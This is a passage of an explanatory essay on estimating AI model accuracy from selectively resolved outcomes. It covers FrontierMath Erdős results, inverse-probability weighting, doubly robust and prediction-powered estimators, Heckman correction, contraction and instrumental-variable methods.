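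A model with a 3% chance on each of the 68 conjectures would solve none of them about one time in eight, so a single score of zero is weak evidence that a model is worse than Astra. Astra's two successes were not luck, though. Epoch AI later gave it more attempts at the same problems, and counting the official run, it solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four, each time for under $300.

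The count also grew with effort in those further runs. With bigger budgets and more attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems (7%) at least once, at a total cost of more than $220,000. Another 172 attempts on 56 of the other problems produced no solutions. The two solutions in the official run cost $218 and $247, but Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at about $10,000, based on $300 an attempt and a 3% success rate.

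Epoch AI also had to correct for a pricing error. It had metered Astra at another model's prices, so failed attempts actually used $545 to $572. After the correction, it dropped a third solution that had cost $405. Without a limit fixed in advance, Epoch AI could easily have kept that solution and reported 4.4%.

The choice of problems still involves some selection. Because Bloom chose only from problems open in August 2026, he couldn't include 146 or 183, which an internal version of Astra had just solved. If both had been in the set and Astra had solved them again, its score would have been 4 out of 70, or 5.7%. That score may be too high, since OpenAI's limit of $2,000 per problem was well above $300.

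By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems (25%), according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a large OpenAI release that month. The 25% is not comparable with Astra's 3%, because it covers everybody's attempts at any cost, and Epoch AI excludes outside solutions from the models' scores.

The published solutions may end up in the training data of later models. Epoch AI handles this by dropping problems solved before a model's training cutoff and comparing all models on the rest. That prevents memorised answers from counting, but it also removes every problem that earlier models got right. On the 51 conjectures still open in late October, Astra's official score would be zero, because the two problems it solved would have been dropped. A later model that scored 2% on those 51 might be far better than one that had scored 3%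 on the original set.

A success rate can depend more on the choice of problems than on the choice of model. First Proof, which Tao's essay describes as an independent assessment, uses research problems that mathematicians have already solved but never posted online. In its second round, expert referees gave a passing grade to at least one of four AI systems on seven of ten problems. Every problem was known to have a fairly short proof, the systems could answer in ordinary prose, and a problem counted toward the 70% if any of the four systems passed, so this result doesn't conflict with the 3% on FrontierMath Erdős.

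A larger effort on the same problems can also greatly change the result. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) reports that the public GPT-6 Astra was given two hours on each of the paper's open problems, and none of its answers passed both of the researchers' checks. OpenAI then tried its internal models and returned 21 proposed solutions, ten of which the researchers considered genuine.

### What a single proof establishes

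OpenAI's October release is a rare case of a company reporting how many problems it tried. OpenAI gave an internal model about 4,000 problems and published 722 papers in 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9%, but this is not quite a success rate, because some of the results make substantial progress on a problem without solving it.

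One such result concerned the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, with deep consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) lists the result as ruling out zeros whose real part is greater than 7/8, while the hypothesis puts the limit at 1/2. In November 2026, AI went on to prove the full hypothesis, which is far harder than almost any problem on the Erdős list.

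A correct proof is correct no matter how many failed attempts went unreported, so the Riemann proof establishes that AI can solve a problem of that difficulty. In contrast, if a drug company runs 20 trials and publishes only the one that worked, the hidden failures are a reason to doubt the published result.

A count of solved problems doesn't establish how likely AI is to solve the next one, or how much computing that would take. Estimating either requires knowing which other problems of similar difficulty the same system attempted, and how much computing it used on each. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result in the October release took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. That average leaves out the computing used on the thousands of problems that produced no result.

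## When does reweighting the resolved cases remove the bias?

An evaluator who knows how likely each kind of case was to resolve can often correct the bias by weighting each resolved case by one divided by that probability. The idea comes from a method Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952 for surveys that are more likely to pick some people than others. If a survey reaches nine in ten townspeople but only one in five villagers, each villager who answers has to count for five people, and each townsperson for about 1.11.

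For unresolved cases, the method is *inverse-probability weighting*: each resolved case counts as one divided by its resolution probability. Write $\pi(X)$ for that probability, $P(R=1 \mid X)$, and $n$ for the number of cases, resolved or not. The estimate of accuracy is

$$\hat\mu_{\text{IPW}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{R_i Y_i}{\pi(X_i)}$$

Unresolved cases have $R=0$, so the formula doesn't use their outcomes. In scenario A, the 567 correct easy answers count as 567/0.9 = 630, and the 30 correct hard answers count as 30/0.2 = 150. The total is 780 out of 1,000, which is the true 78%.

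The match is exact because the resolved tasks in the example have exactly the expected numbers. With real data, chance disturbs the counts, but the estimate is still right on average:

$$E\left[\frac{RY}{\pi(X)}\right] = E\left[\frac{E[R \mid X]\,E[Y \mid X]}{\pi(X)}\right] = E\big[E[Y \mid X]\big] = E[Y]$$

The first step splits the average of $RY$ among cases with the same features into a product. This is valid if resolution is unrelated to the outcome among those cases, which is the definition of missing at random. Scenario B doesn't meet this condition, and the same weights give 85.5% there. The second step cancels $E[R \mid X]$ against $\pi(X)$, which equals it. This requires $\pi(X)$ to be above zero for every kind of case, a condition known as *positivity*.

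Chance can still distort the estimate from a single record. Suppose 70 hard tasks happen to resolve instead of 60, and the model got 35 of them right. The estimate rises to 80.5%, and a model that got everything right would score 105%. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$ prevents scores above 100% but introduces a small bias, and here gives 76.7%. Using the observed resolution rate for hard tasks, 70/300, instead of the true 20% gives 78% again. Probabilities estimated from the record can therefore work better than the true ones, because they adjust for chance imbalances.

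### The price of large weights

Weighting makes an estimate less precise. If every outcome has variance $\sigma^2$, a weighted average has variance $\sigma^2 \sum w^2 / (\sum w)^2$. An ordinary average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2}$$

cases would have the same variance, so this number is the *effective sample size*. In scenario A the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares to 2,278, so the 690 resolved tasks are worth about 439. That is a big improvement on the unweighted record, whose bias made it only about as accurate as 23 randomly chosen tasks.

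If only 2% of hard tasks resolved, the six resolved hard tasks would each have a weight of 50, and the effective sample size would fall to about 63. One more correct answer among the six would raise the estimate from 78% to 83%. Even 63 is slightly too high, because the formula treats all outcomes as equally variable, but a task with a 50% chance of success is less predictable than one with a 90% chance. Allowing for this lowers the effective sample size to about 45, and in scenario A from 439 to about 386.

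Analysts often cap large weights, a practice called trimming or clipping. The table shows the effect of capping when six hard tasks resolve and the analyst divides by the sum of the weights. Random error is the standard error, and overall error combines it with the bias.

| Largest weight allowed | Effective sample size | Average estimate | Random error (points) | Overall error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
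| 50 (no trimming) | 63 | 78.0% | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 35 | 102 | 80.8% | 4.8 | 5.5 |
| 25 | 160 | 82.9% | 3.7 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 419 | 86.8% | 2.0 | 9.1 |

Mild trimming helps slightly here, but heavy trimming hurts, even though lowering the cap keeps raising the effective sample size. Each reduction in the cap also moves the estimate back towards the uncorrected 89.6%. Choosing the best cap requires knowing how much worse the model does on hard tasks, and six answers are too few to estimate that.

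### Tests with known answers

In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) applied such weights to recommender systems, after other machine-learning researchers had used them for different problems. People mostly rate films they chose to watch, and they tend to choose films they will like, so few low ratings are recorded. Schnabel and colleagues started from real ratings of 1,683 films by 944 users, filled in the missing ones with a prediction method, and adjusted the result to give a realistic spread. They treated this full table as the truth and revealed about 5% of it, making a one-star rating 64 times less likely to appear than a four- or five-star one.

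They then scored several made-up recommenders, including two that were perfect except for one kind of mistake:

| Mistake | True average error | Unweighted estimate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting five stars for some one-star films | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| Predicting five stars for the same number of four-star films | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

Without weights, the worse recommender looks far better because its mistakes are on films that hardly anyone rates. Weighting restores the correct ranking and values.

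In this experiment, the chance of seeing a rating depended on the rating itself, so the data were missing not at random. Weighting still worked because the researchers had set the probabilities and therefore knew them. An evaluator usually has to estimate them, and can't learn how resolution depends on the outcome from a record that lacks the outcomes of unresolved cases.

In a test on Yahoo song ratings, Schnabel and colleagues got around this by setting aside a few ratings of randomly chosen songs. From these they estimated how much a listener's opinion of a song affected the chance of rating it. Training a recommender with the resulting weights cut its mean squared error on other randomly chosen songs from 1.891 to 0.989. In a second test, 290 online workers rated coats in a simulated shop. The researchers estimated the weights only from recorded features, such as age group and type of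 coat, and the error fell from 1.202 to 1.093.

In 2022 simulations by Corbin and colleagues, weighting corrected the estimates of a prediction model's AUROC, sensitivity, specificity and accuracy. The model's true AUROC was 0.84, but the unweighted estimate was 0.68 when hard cases were more likely to have a known outcome and 0.91 when easy ones were. Weighting brought the estimate back to 0.84 both times. The weighted estimates were less precise, however. The interval for accuracy ran from 0.73 to 0.78, compared with 0.75 to 0.76 when every outcome was known.

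A model is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the patients it gives a 70% risk turn out to be ill. Calibration needed no correction in those two scenarios, because patients with the same features had the same risk whether or not their outcomes were recorded. When selection depended on the label, weighting corrected both calibration and the share of positive predictions that were correct, but again only because the simulation supplied the true probabilities.

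### Predicting the missing outcomes

An evaluator can use the resolved cases to predict the outcomes of the others instead of reweighting. Lenders have long done this, because they see repayment only for applicants they approved. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) describes the practice, which lenders call reject inference. In the paper's experiments, prediction could produce models with smaller disparities between groups than reweighting did.

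Let $\hat m(X)$ be the predicted chance that an answer is correct given its features. The estimated accuracy is the average of $\hat m(X)$ over all cases. In scenario A, the predictions based on the resolved tasks are 90% for easy tasks and 50% for hard ones, so the estimate is (700 × 0.9 + 300 × 0.5)/1,000, or 78%.

With two groups, prediction and weighting by the observed resolution rates always agree. They can disagree when there are many features and the evaluator has to fit a model. Prediction avoids huge weights, but a fitted model will give a prediction even for kinds of task with no resolved cases, and that prediction may be badly wrong. Both methods need outcomes to be missing at random, since otherwise the resolved cases are a poor guide to unresolved ones with the same features.

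Work by James Robins, Andrea Rotnitzky and others in the 1990s led to an estimator that combines the two:

$$\hat\mu_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat m(X_i) + \frac{R_i}{\hat\pi(X_i)}\big(Y_i - \hat m(X_i)\big)\right]$$

The method starts with a prediction for every case, then weights the prediction errors on resolved cases to estimate the average error over all cases.

To see why this helps, let $m(X)$ and $\pi(X)$ be the true values and $\hat m(X)$ and $\hat\pi(X)$ the estimates. If outcomes are missing at random, the bias is

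$$E\left[\big(\hat m(X) - m(X)\big)\left(1 - \frac{\pi(X)}{\hat\pi(X)}\right)\right]$$

The first bracket is zero if the predictions are right, and the second is zero if the probabilities are right. One correct model is therefore enough, which is why statisticians call the estimator *doubly robust*. Here is scenario A with mistaken assumptions about hard tasks, for which the true accuracy is 50% and the true resolution probability 20%:

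| Assumed accuracy | Assumed resolution probability | Prediction alone | Weighting alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| 80% | 20% | 87% | 78% | 78% |
| 50% | 40% | 78% | 70.5% | 78% |
| 80% | 40% | 87% | 70.5% | 82.5% |

When both models are slightly wrong, the bias is the product of two small errors. If predictions are 10 points too high and resolution probabilities are off by about 10%, the bias is only about one point. But the bias can be large if either error is large. If the evaluator in the last row had assumed a resolution probability of 5% instead of 40%, the doubly robust estimate would be 51%, much further from the truth than the estimate from prediction alone.

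### Correcting cheap AI judgments

AI models can now grade answers far more cheaply than people can, but their grades may be biased. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, propose using a few trusted outcomes to correct many cheap predictions. If $f$ is the AI judge's grade, the estimate is

$$\hat\mu_{\text{PP}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_j) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(f(X_i) - Y_i\big)$$

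The first term is the judge's average grade on $N$ answers that no person has checked. The second is the judge's average error on $k$ answers that people have checked.

Suppose a judge grades 10,000 answers and accepts 86% of them. Reviewers check another 100, chosen at random, and find 76 correct, while the judge accepts 84 of those. The judge's acceptance rate is 8 points too high on this sample, so the estimated share of correct answers in the 10,000 is 86 − 8, or 78%. The reviewers' sample alone would have given 76%.

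The gain in precision depends on how often the judge errs. Suppose the judge typically accepts 10 wrong answers in every 100 and rejects two right ones. The standard error is then 3.4 points, compared with 4.1 for the 100 reviewed answers alone. Without the judge, reviewers would have to check about 150 answers to get the same precision.

Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that related methods already existed in survey statistics and missing-data research. Their method is essentially the doubly robust estimator, with the judge supplying the predictions and every answer equally likely to get a human check. Because the evaluator chooses the sample, the resolution probability is known, and a bad judge makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

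*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) uses $R^2$, the share of the variation in human ratings that the AI ratings predict, to calculate how many human ratings an AI judge can replace. With an $R^2$ of 0.70, 65 human ratings and 2,000 AI ratings are as informative as 200 human ratings. However many AI ratings there are, matching 200 human ratings still requires at least 200 × (1 − 0.70) = 60 human ratings.

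Agreement rates can make a judge look more useful than it is. The judge in the example agrees with reviewers 88% of the time, but a judge that accepted everything would agree 78% of the time. The example judge's $R^2$ is about 0.39, so even unlimited judgments from it would reduce the number of human ratings needed by at most 39%.

Human ratings are most valuable where the judge is weakest. In one of Kim's examples, $R^2$ is 0.8 for half of 1,000 items and 0.3 for the other half. Matching the precision of 200 human ratings takes at least 94 ratings, with 33 from the first half and 61 from the second. Sampling both halves at the same rate would take about 101, only slightly more. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) proves that leaving out the predictions where they point the wrong way can make an estimate more precise.

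All this assumes that people rate a sample chosen with known probabilities. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) tested what happens when raters drop out more often on some items, and when the raters and conversations differ from those the evaluator cares about. Their two datasets, PRISM and DICES, contain real conversations with chatbots. For PRISM, where ratings of helpfulness run from 1 to 100, they used GPT-5's ratings in place of human ones so that they knew the true average. For DICES, they used people's ratings of harmfulness.

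The table gives averages over many conditions. A method's 95% intervals should contain the true value 95% of the time. PPI++ refines prediction-powered inference by adjusting how much it relies on the judge.

| Method | Average error, PRISM (points) | Intervals containing the truth, PRISM | Intervals containing the truth, DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of ratings | 1.30 | 0% | 0% |
| Weighting alone | 25.49 | 0% | 7% |
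| Prediction alone | 0.83 | 2% | 4% |
| PPI++ | 1.03 | 0% | 1% |
| Doubly robust, weights built from separate models | 0.68 | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, weights learned directly | 0.46 | 93% | 86% |

On PRISM, PPI++ was off by only about one point, but its intervals were so narrow that they never contained the true value. Weighting alone did far worse than no correction. Schnabel and colleagues, however, had found that weighting with even badly estimated probabilities never did worse than ignoring the problem. They estimated how rating behaviour varied across five star levels, whereas Guerdan and colleagues had to estimate weights from the text of conversations, which is much harder. Guerdan and colleagues also did not divide their weighting estimate by the sum of the weights, so any error in that sum directly affected the result.

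The methods in the last two rows of the table estimate the weights differently. The weaker one fits one model for dropout and another for the mismatch between populations, then divides one estimate by the other, which can magnify small errors. The better one learns the ratio in one step, but its intervals for DICES still contained the true value less often than they should have.

### Cases that nobody ever checks

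Reweighting can't correct for a kind of case that never resolves, because there are no resolved cases of that kind to weight. Suppose 50 of the 300 hard tasks are so long that nobody ever checks them. The model got 10 of those right and 770 of the other 950, so its true accuracy is 78%. Suppose also that weighting recovers the 770 exactly. Dividing 770 by all 1,000 tasks gives 77%, which counts all 50 long tasks as failures. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives 81.1%, which assumes the model did as well on the long tasks as on the rest. The record contains no evidence for either assumption.

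*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that positivity rarely holds when expert decisions determine which outcomes become known. The cases that experts find easiest may never get a label. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail, so there may be no record of how they behave on release. Positivity can fail in this way even if the database contains everything the experts knew.

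Their remedy is to fill in missing outcomes with the experts' judgment when the experts agree. They train a model to predict the experts' decisions. If the model gives a case less than a 5% chance of getting a label, they add the case to the training data with that judgment as its outcome. For example, if judges almost never release a certain kind of defendant, the new data record those defendants as people who would have failed to appear or reoffended. Inverse-probability weights can then correct for the remaining, less extreme selection.

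De-Arteaga and colleagues tried this on data from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using only the first referral for each of 47,305 children. Call workers decide which referrals to investigate, and only for those did the researchers know the outcome, which was whether the authorities placed the child outside the home within two years. Adding the workers' judgments made little difference to overall performance, probably because few referrals were of a kind that workers almost always declined to investigate.

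The remedy helped much more in a version of the data with partly invented decisions and outcomes. In that version, a model trained only on known outcomes often gave high risk scores to children whom the workers had confidently and correctly judged to be safe. Testing the model on known outcomes did not reveal these errors. But the researchers had constructed the data so that the workers' confident judgments were right. The result therefore shows that the method works if experts' confident judgments are right, but does not test whether real experts meet that condition.

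Experts may also agree because they share a mistake, such as a self-fulfilling belief about which coma patients can recover, and the mistake would then enter the training data as fact. A later version of the method in De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, checks whether a prediction of the experts' decision rests on the past decisions of many experts or only one or two. This guards against mistaking one person's habit for a consensus, but it can't detect an error that all the experts share. The paper acknowledges that the observed data alone can't validate the assumption that agreement means correctness.

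An evaluator who controls the decision can instead give every kind of case some chance of resolving. Corbin and colleagues consider a model that alerts doctors when a laboratory test isn't worth ordering because its result is predictable. If doctors follow the alerts, the hospital loses the results the model was surest about, so the model seems to get worse. In simulations with three kinds of test, its measured AUROC was up to 20% too low. Withholding a random 5% of alerts, and counting each of those results 20 times, gave the right value on average. The estimates became more variable as the withheld share shrank.

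Platforms that rank language models have similar control, because they choose which two models' answers each user sees. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) weights each vote by the inverse of the probability that the platform would show that pair, and combines the votes with an AI judge's predictions. Such platforms need the extra precision. In October 2026, the data for the top model on the mathematics leaderboard of one such platform, Arena, were compatible with any rank from 1 to 29.

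Their method requires every pair to keep some minimum chance of appearing. A good AI judge allows a lower minimum, so the platform can show expensive models less often. In their synthetic experiments, this cut costs by up to 53% without losing precision. But Sargent and colleagues prove that if a pair's chance of appearing shrinks towards zero, no well-behaved estimate of its win rate can improve at the usual pace, at which four times as many votes halve the error. This holds even with an AI judge, as long as human preferences contain some randomness that the judge can't predict.

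## What if resolution depends on the outcome itself?

In scenario B, correct answers to hard tasks resolve three times as often as wrong ones, so weighting by difficulty gives 85.5% instead of the true 78%. The weighting scales the 45 resolved correct answers to hard tasks up to 45/0.2 = 225, but the model got only 150 hard tasks right.

Another recorded feature might solve this. If correct answers resolved more often only because their tasks came with automated tests, the evaluator could weight by difficulty and by whether a task had tests. Without such a feature, the evaluator needs information from outside the record.

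### One record, several true accuracies

Let $q$ be the model's true accuracy on hard tasks, and let $r_c$ and $r_w$ be the chances that a correct and a wrong hard answer resolve. Of the 300 hard tasks, 15% resolved as correct and 5% as wrong, so

$$q\,r_c = 0.15 \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1-q)\,r_w = 0.05$$

These are two equations with three unknowns. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{3}{\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{r_c}{r_w}$$

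Every value of $\kappa$ that keeps both chances at or below 100% gives a different true accuracy, and all of them fit the record perfectly:

| $\kappa$ | Correct hard answers that resolve | Wrong hard answers that resolve | Accuracy on hard tasks | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17.5% | 35% | 86% | 88.7% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 75% | 85.5% |
| 3 | 30% | 10% | 50% | 78.0% |
| 9 | 60% | 6.7% | 25% | 70.5% |

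Weighting by difficulty amounts to choosing the second row. Scenario B is the third. Statisticians say that $q$ is *not identified*, meaning that different values of it predict exactly the same data. (The table takes the easy tasks as recorded without bias. They have the same problem, but it matters less because 90% of them resolved.)

Knowing $\kappa$ would be enough to find $q$. The hard part is learning it from somewhere other than the record.

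### Heckman's two equations

In the 1970s the economist James Heckman worked on a similar problem with wages. A survey can record a wage only for people who work, and people who would earn little may decide not to. Heckman therefore jointly modeled the wage and the decision to work.

Here $Y$ is a numerical score, such as a grade from 0 to 100, and $X$ is a recorded feature such as difficulty. $Z$ is a variable that affects whether a case resolves but not its score. The first equation describes resolution and the second the score:

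$$R = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \alpha + \gamma X + \delta Z + u > 0$$

$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta X + \varepsilon$$

The terms $u$ and $\varepsilon$ stand for everything unrecorded. Heckman assumed that they jointly follow a normal distribution, with $u$ scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Let $\rho$ be their correlation and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of $\varepsilon$. If $\rho$ is positive, answers with good scores are more likely to resolve than their recorded features suggest.

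Write $t$ for $\alpha + \gamma X + \delta Z$. A case resolves when $u$ is above $-t$, and the average of $u$ above that threshold is $\varphi(t)/\Phi(t)$, where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard normal curve and $\Phi$ the area to its left. Under joint normality, $\varepsilon$ equals $\rho\sigma u$ plus noise that has nothing to do with resolution. The average score among resolved cases is therefore

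$$E[Y \mid X, Z, R=1] = \beta_0 + \beta X + \rho\sigma\,\frac{\varphi(t)}{\Phi(t)}$$

The last term is the correction. The fraction in it, called the *inverse Mills ratio*, grows as resolution gets rarer. An analyst first estimates $t$ for each case, using all the cases, resolved or not. The analyst then computes the ratio for the resolved cases and adds it to an ordinary regression as another variable. If its coefficient is zero, unrecorded factors produced no selection bias, provided the model is right.

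Suppose reviewers grade hard answers from 0 to 100. The true average is 50, the standard deviation is 20 and $\rho$ is 0.5. Half of the 300 answers arrive in quiet weeks, when 36% resolve, and half in busy weeks, when 4% do. The inverse Mills ratios are 1.04 and 2.15, so the resolved answers average 60.4 in quiet weeks and 71.5 in busy ones. If the answers are equally good in both kinds of week, only selection can explain the gap. Solving

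$$60.4 = \mu + 1.04\,c \qquad\text{and}\qquad 71.5 = \mu + 2.15\,c$$

gives $c = 10$, which is $\rho\sigma$, and $\mu = 50$, the true average. The raw average of the 60 resolved answers is 61.5.

The correction is imprecise because only six answers resolved in busy weeks. Its standard error is about 8 points, not much smaller than the 11.5 points of bias it removes.

It also depends heavily on $u$ following a normal curve. If $u$ were spread evenly over a range instead, the same two averages, 60.4 and 71.5, would imply a true average of 38. Sixty resolved answers are far too few to tell the two shapes apart. When outcomes are either right or wrong, analysts use a related model in which a second hidden normal variable determines correctness, so that model also depends on the normal curve.

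The variable $Z$ matters even more. It must affect resolution but not the outcome, a requirement called an *exclusion restriction*. Without $Z$, an analyst can separate selection from the effect of difficulty only because the inverse Mills ratio is a curve and the effect of difficulty is a straight line. The curve is nearly straight, however. As the resolution probability falls from 50% to 7%, the ratio rises from 0.80 to 1.94 and stays within about 0.04 of a straight line. A regression without $Z$ can therefore hardly distinguish "harder tasks get lower scores" from "harder tasks resolve more selectively".

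Correcting with a poor choice of $Z$ can be worse than not correcting at all. Suppose the model's answers really are 3 points worse in busy weeks, perhaps because people send more complicated tasks then. The correction gives 52.8 when the true average is 48.5, which is still better than the raw average. But if 21% of answers resolved in quiet weeks and 19% in busy ones, the same 3-point difference would push the estimate to 124, above the scale's maximum of 100. When $Z$ barely changes the resolution rate, the calculation divides by a very small number, which magnifies the error from any violation of the exclusion restriction.

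### Comparing an algorithm with stricter judges

A variable that affects only resolution can be hard to find. Where several people make the same kind of decision, the choice of decision-maker may be one. Courts often assign defendants to judges more or less at random, and some judges release many more people than others. So the defendants whom a strict judge jails resemble some whom a lenient judge releases, and the lenient judge's records show how those defendants behaved after release.

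*The Selective Labels Problem* uses such differences in a method called *contraction*, which compares an algorithm with human decision-makers without guessing what any jailed defendant would have done. Suppose two judges each get 1,000 randomly assigned defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 240 miss their hearing. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 150 do. Contraction then works as follows:

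1. Take the 900 defendants whom the lenient judge released, since all of their outcomes are known.
2. Have the algorithm rank them by predicted risk, without seeing the outcomes.
3. Remove the 200 with the highest predicted risk, as if the algorithm had jailed them. That leaves 700 of the original 1,000, which matches the strict judge's release rate.
4. Count the missed hearings among those 700 and compare the number with the strict judge's 150.

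If 110 of the 200 missed their hearings, 130 missed hearings remain. The algorithm would have jailed as many people as the strict judge did, with 20 fewer missed hearings. Judges may have noticed things in the courtroom that weren't in the algorithm's data, but that doesn't invalidate the comparison, because every outcome in it happened.

Comparing the judges requires random assignment. If the lenient judge handled mostly minor offences, the 130 would partly reflect an easier caseload. The comparison also requires a lot of cases. With 1,000 defendants per judge, the difference of 20 has a standard error of about 16, so it could easily be due to chance.

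Contraction can't evaluate a policy more lenient than the most lenient judge, since nobody knows how the extra people released would behave. It also doesn't evaluate the algorithm alone, because the 300 people in jail are the 100 the lenient judge jailed plus 200 the algorithm chose. If the algorithm would have released 40 of the judge's 100 and jailed 40 others instead, its own result could be better or worse than 130.

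*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared an algorithm with bail judges, using the near-random assignment of cases to judges along with other strategies. In one policy simulation, following the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced the jailing rate by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

Judges who jail the "wrong" people by the algorithm's standard may have aims that are not built into the algorithm, such as preventing violence in particular or avoiding racial inequity. But Kleinberg and colleagues found that using the algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities.

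The two percentages rest on stronger assumptions than the contraction example did. A rule that decides every case afresh would release some people whom even lenient judges jailed, so estimating its effects means assuming how those people would have behaved. If judges had good reasons for jailing them that the files don't record, the true gains are smaller. D'Amour describes newer work by Ben-Michael and colleagues that improves on the heuristics people use for such comparisons and applies the new methods in criminal justice.

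### Estimating accuracy from differences between reviewers

Contraction ranks decision rules, but it doesn't estimate how often all defendants would fail to appear, or how many of a model's answers are correct. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, treat the assigned decision-maker as an *instrument*, the general name for a variable like Heckman's $Z$. Under certain conditions, the chance that $Y=1$ for cases with features $X$ is

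$$P(Y=1 \mid X) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(RY, Z \mid X)}{\mathrm{Cov}(R, Z \mid X)}$$

The calculation is simple with two decision-makers. Suppose two reviewers are each randomly assigned 150 of the hard tasks. The first resolves 39, with 27 correct and 12 wrong. The second resolves 21, with 18 correct and 3 wrong. Together they produce scenario B's 45 correct and 15 wrong. The first reviewer resolves 18 more tasks than the second and gets 9 more correct, so the estimated accuracy is 9/18, or 50%. This equals the true accuracy, even though accuracy on the tasks each reviewer resolved is much higher (69% and 86%).

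An instrument must satisfy three standard conditions. The decision-makers must differ in how often they resolve cases. Among cases with the same recorded features, assignment must be unrelated to the outcome and to anything unrecorded. The decision-maker may affect whether an outcome becomes known, but not which outcome is recorded. This third condition holds when the outcome is a plain fact, such as whether a defendant came to court. It fails if a hasty reviewer marks wrong answers as correct.

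The formula also requires the gap between the reviewers' resolution rates to be unrelated to correctness if its answer is to be exact. In the example, the first reviewer was 12 percentage points more likely than the second to resolve any hard task, right or wrong. The table shows what happens when the gap depends on correctness. In every row, the true accuracy is 50% and the combined record is the same.

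| How the first reviewer differs from the second | First: correct, wrong | Second: correct, wrong | Extra: correct, wrong | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 points more likely to resolve any task | 27, 12 | 18, 3 | 9, 9 | 50% |
| Twice as likely to resolve any task | 30, 10 | 15, 5 | 15, 5 | 75% |
| More likely mainly to resolve wrong answers | 24, 12 | 21, 3 | 3, 9 | 25% |

The second row is the most worrying because it is so ordinary. One reviewer gets through twice as much work, and both find correct answers easier to confirm. The formula then corrects nothing, and the evaluator can't see the problem in the reviewers' records because both have a recorded accuracy of 75%. In the other rows, the two recorded accuracies differ. If the difference is too large to be chance, the evaluator can conclude that outcomes are not missing at random given difficulty, as long as assignment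 was random and the reviewers record outcomes correctly.

Heckman's model and this formula can give different results for the same data. For the quiet and busy weeks, the formula gives an average score of 59, while Heckman's model gives 50. The formula treats the extra answers resolved in quiet weeks as representative of all hard answers, while Heckman's model allows for the possibility that they are still better than average. Heckman's model is right here, but only because the example was built to fit it.

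Chen and colleagues prove that the formula holds only when the extra condition does, and they call the assumptions behind exact identification overly strong. When those assumptions fail, they derive a range for a classifier's error rate. They can also train a classifier under either set of assumptions. With two possible labels and the exact formula, they assign each kind of case the label with the higher probability under the formula. They give the case more weight the further that probability is from 50%, so mistakes on close calls count for little.

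### Knowing who responds

An evaluator with no instrument may still know roughly how large $\kappa$ is. If experience with similar tasks suggests that correct hard answers are two to four times as likely to resolve as wrong ones, then accuracy on hard tasks is between 43% and 60%, and overall accuracy is between 76% and 81%.

A known total can do the same job. Suppose doctors test 1,000 of 10,000 people for a disease and find that 200 are ill. If 5% of the whole group is known to have the disease, then 500 people are ill, so 300 of the 9,000 untested people (3.3%) must be ill. In 2024 Sidhika Balachandar, Nikhil Garg and Emma Pierson used known disease prevalence in this way to improve risk predictions when outcomes are missing for untested patients. The total determines the average risk among untested people, but working out who is at risk still takes a model of how doctors choose whom to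 test. The prevalence figure also has to include undiagnosed cases. Somebody evaluating an AI model usually wants to find the total itself, so any outside knowledge has to be about who responds.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tested that kind of knowledge on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of chatbot answers. Few users leave a rating, and annoyed users are more likely to. The researchers took 20,000 answers that GPT-4 had already scored and counted those with at least 7 out of 10 as good. They sorted the answers into 18 topics and simulated which answers users would rate. Depending on the topic, the simulated users rated 2% to 12% of good answers and were up to ten times as likely to rate a bad one. They never gave a thumbs-up to a bad answer or a thumbs-down to a good one.

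Although 62.5% of answers were good, only 26.2% of the ratings were positive. Weighting by topic raised the estimate only to 37.9%, because it can't correct for the fact that, within a topic, annoyed users are more likely to leave a rating.

The researchers then fitted a model with separate response rates for good and bad answers, and gave it two *priors*, probability distributions that describe beliefs held before seeing the data. Under these priors, a good answer had around a 7% chance of getting a rating, and a bad answer was around 2.5 times as likely to get one. Neither prior was about how good the chatbot is. The estimate rose to 54.8%, with a 95% interval from 37.6% to 72.0%.

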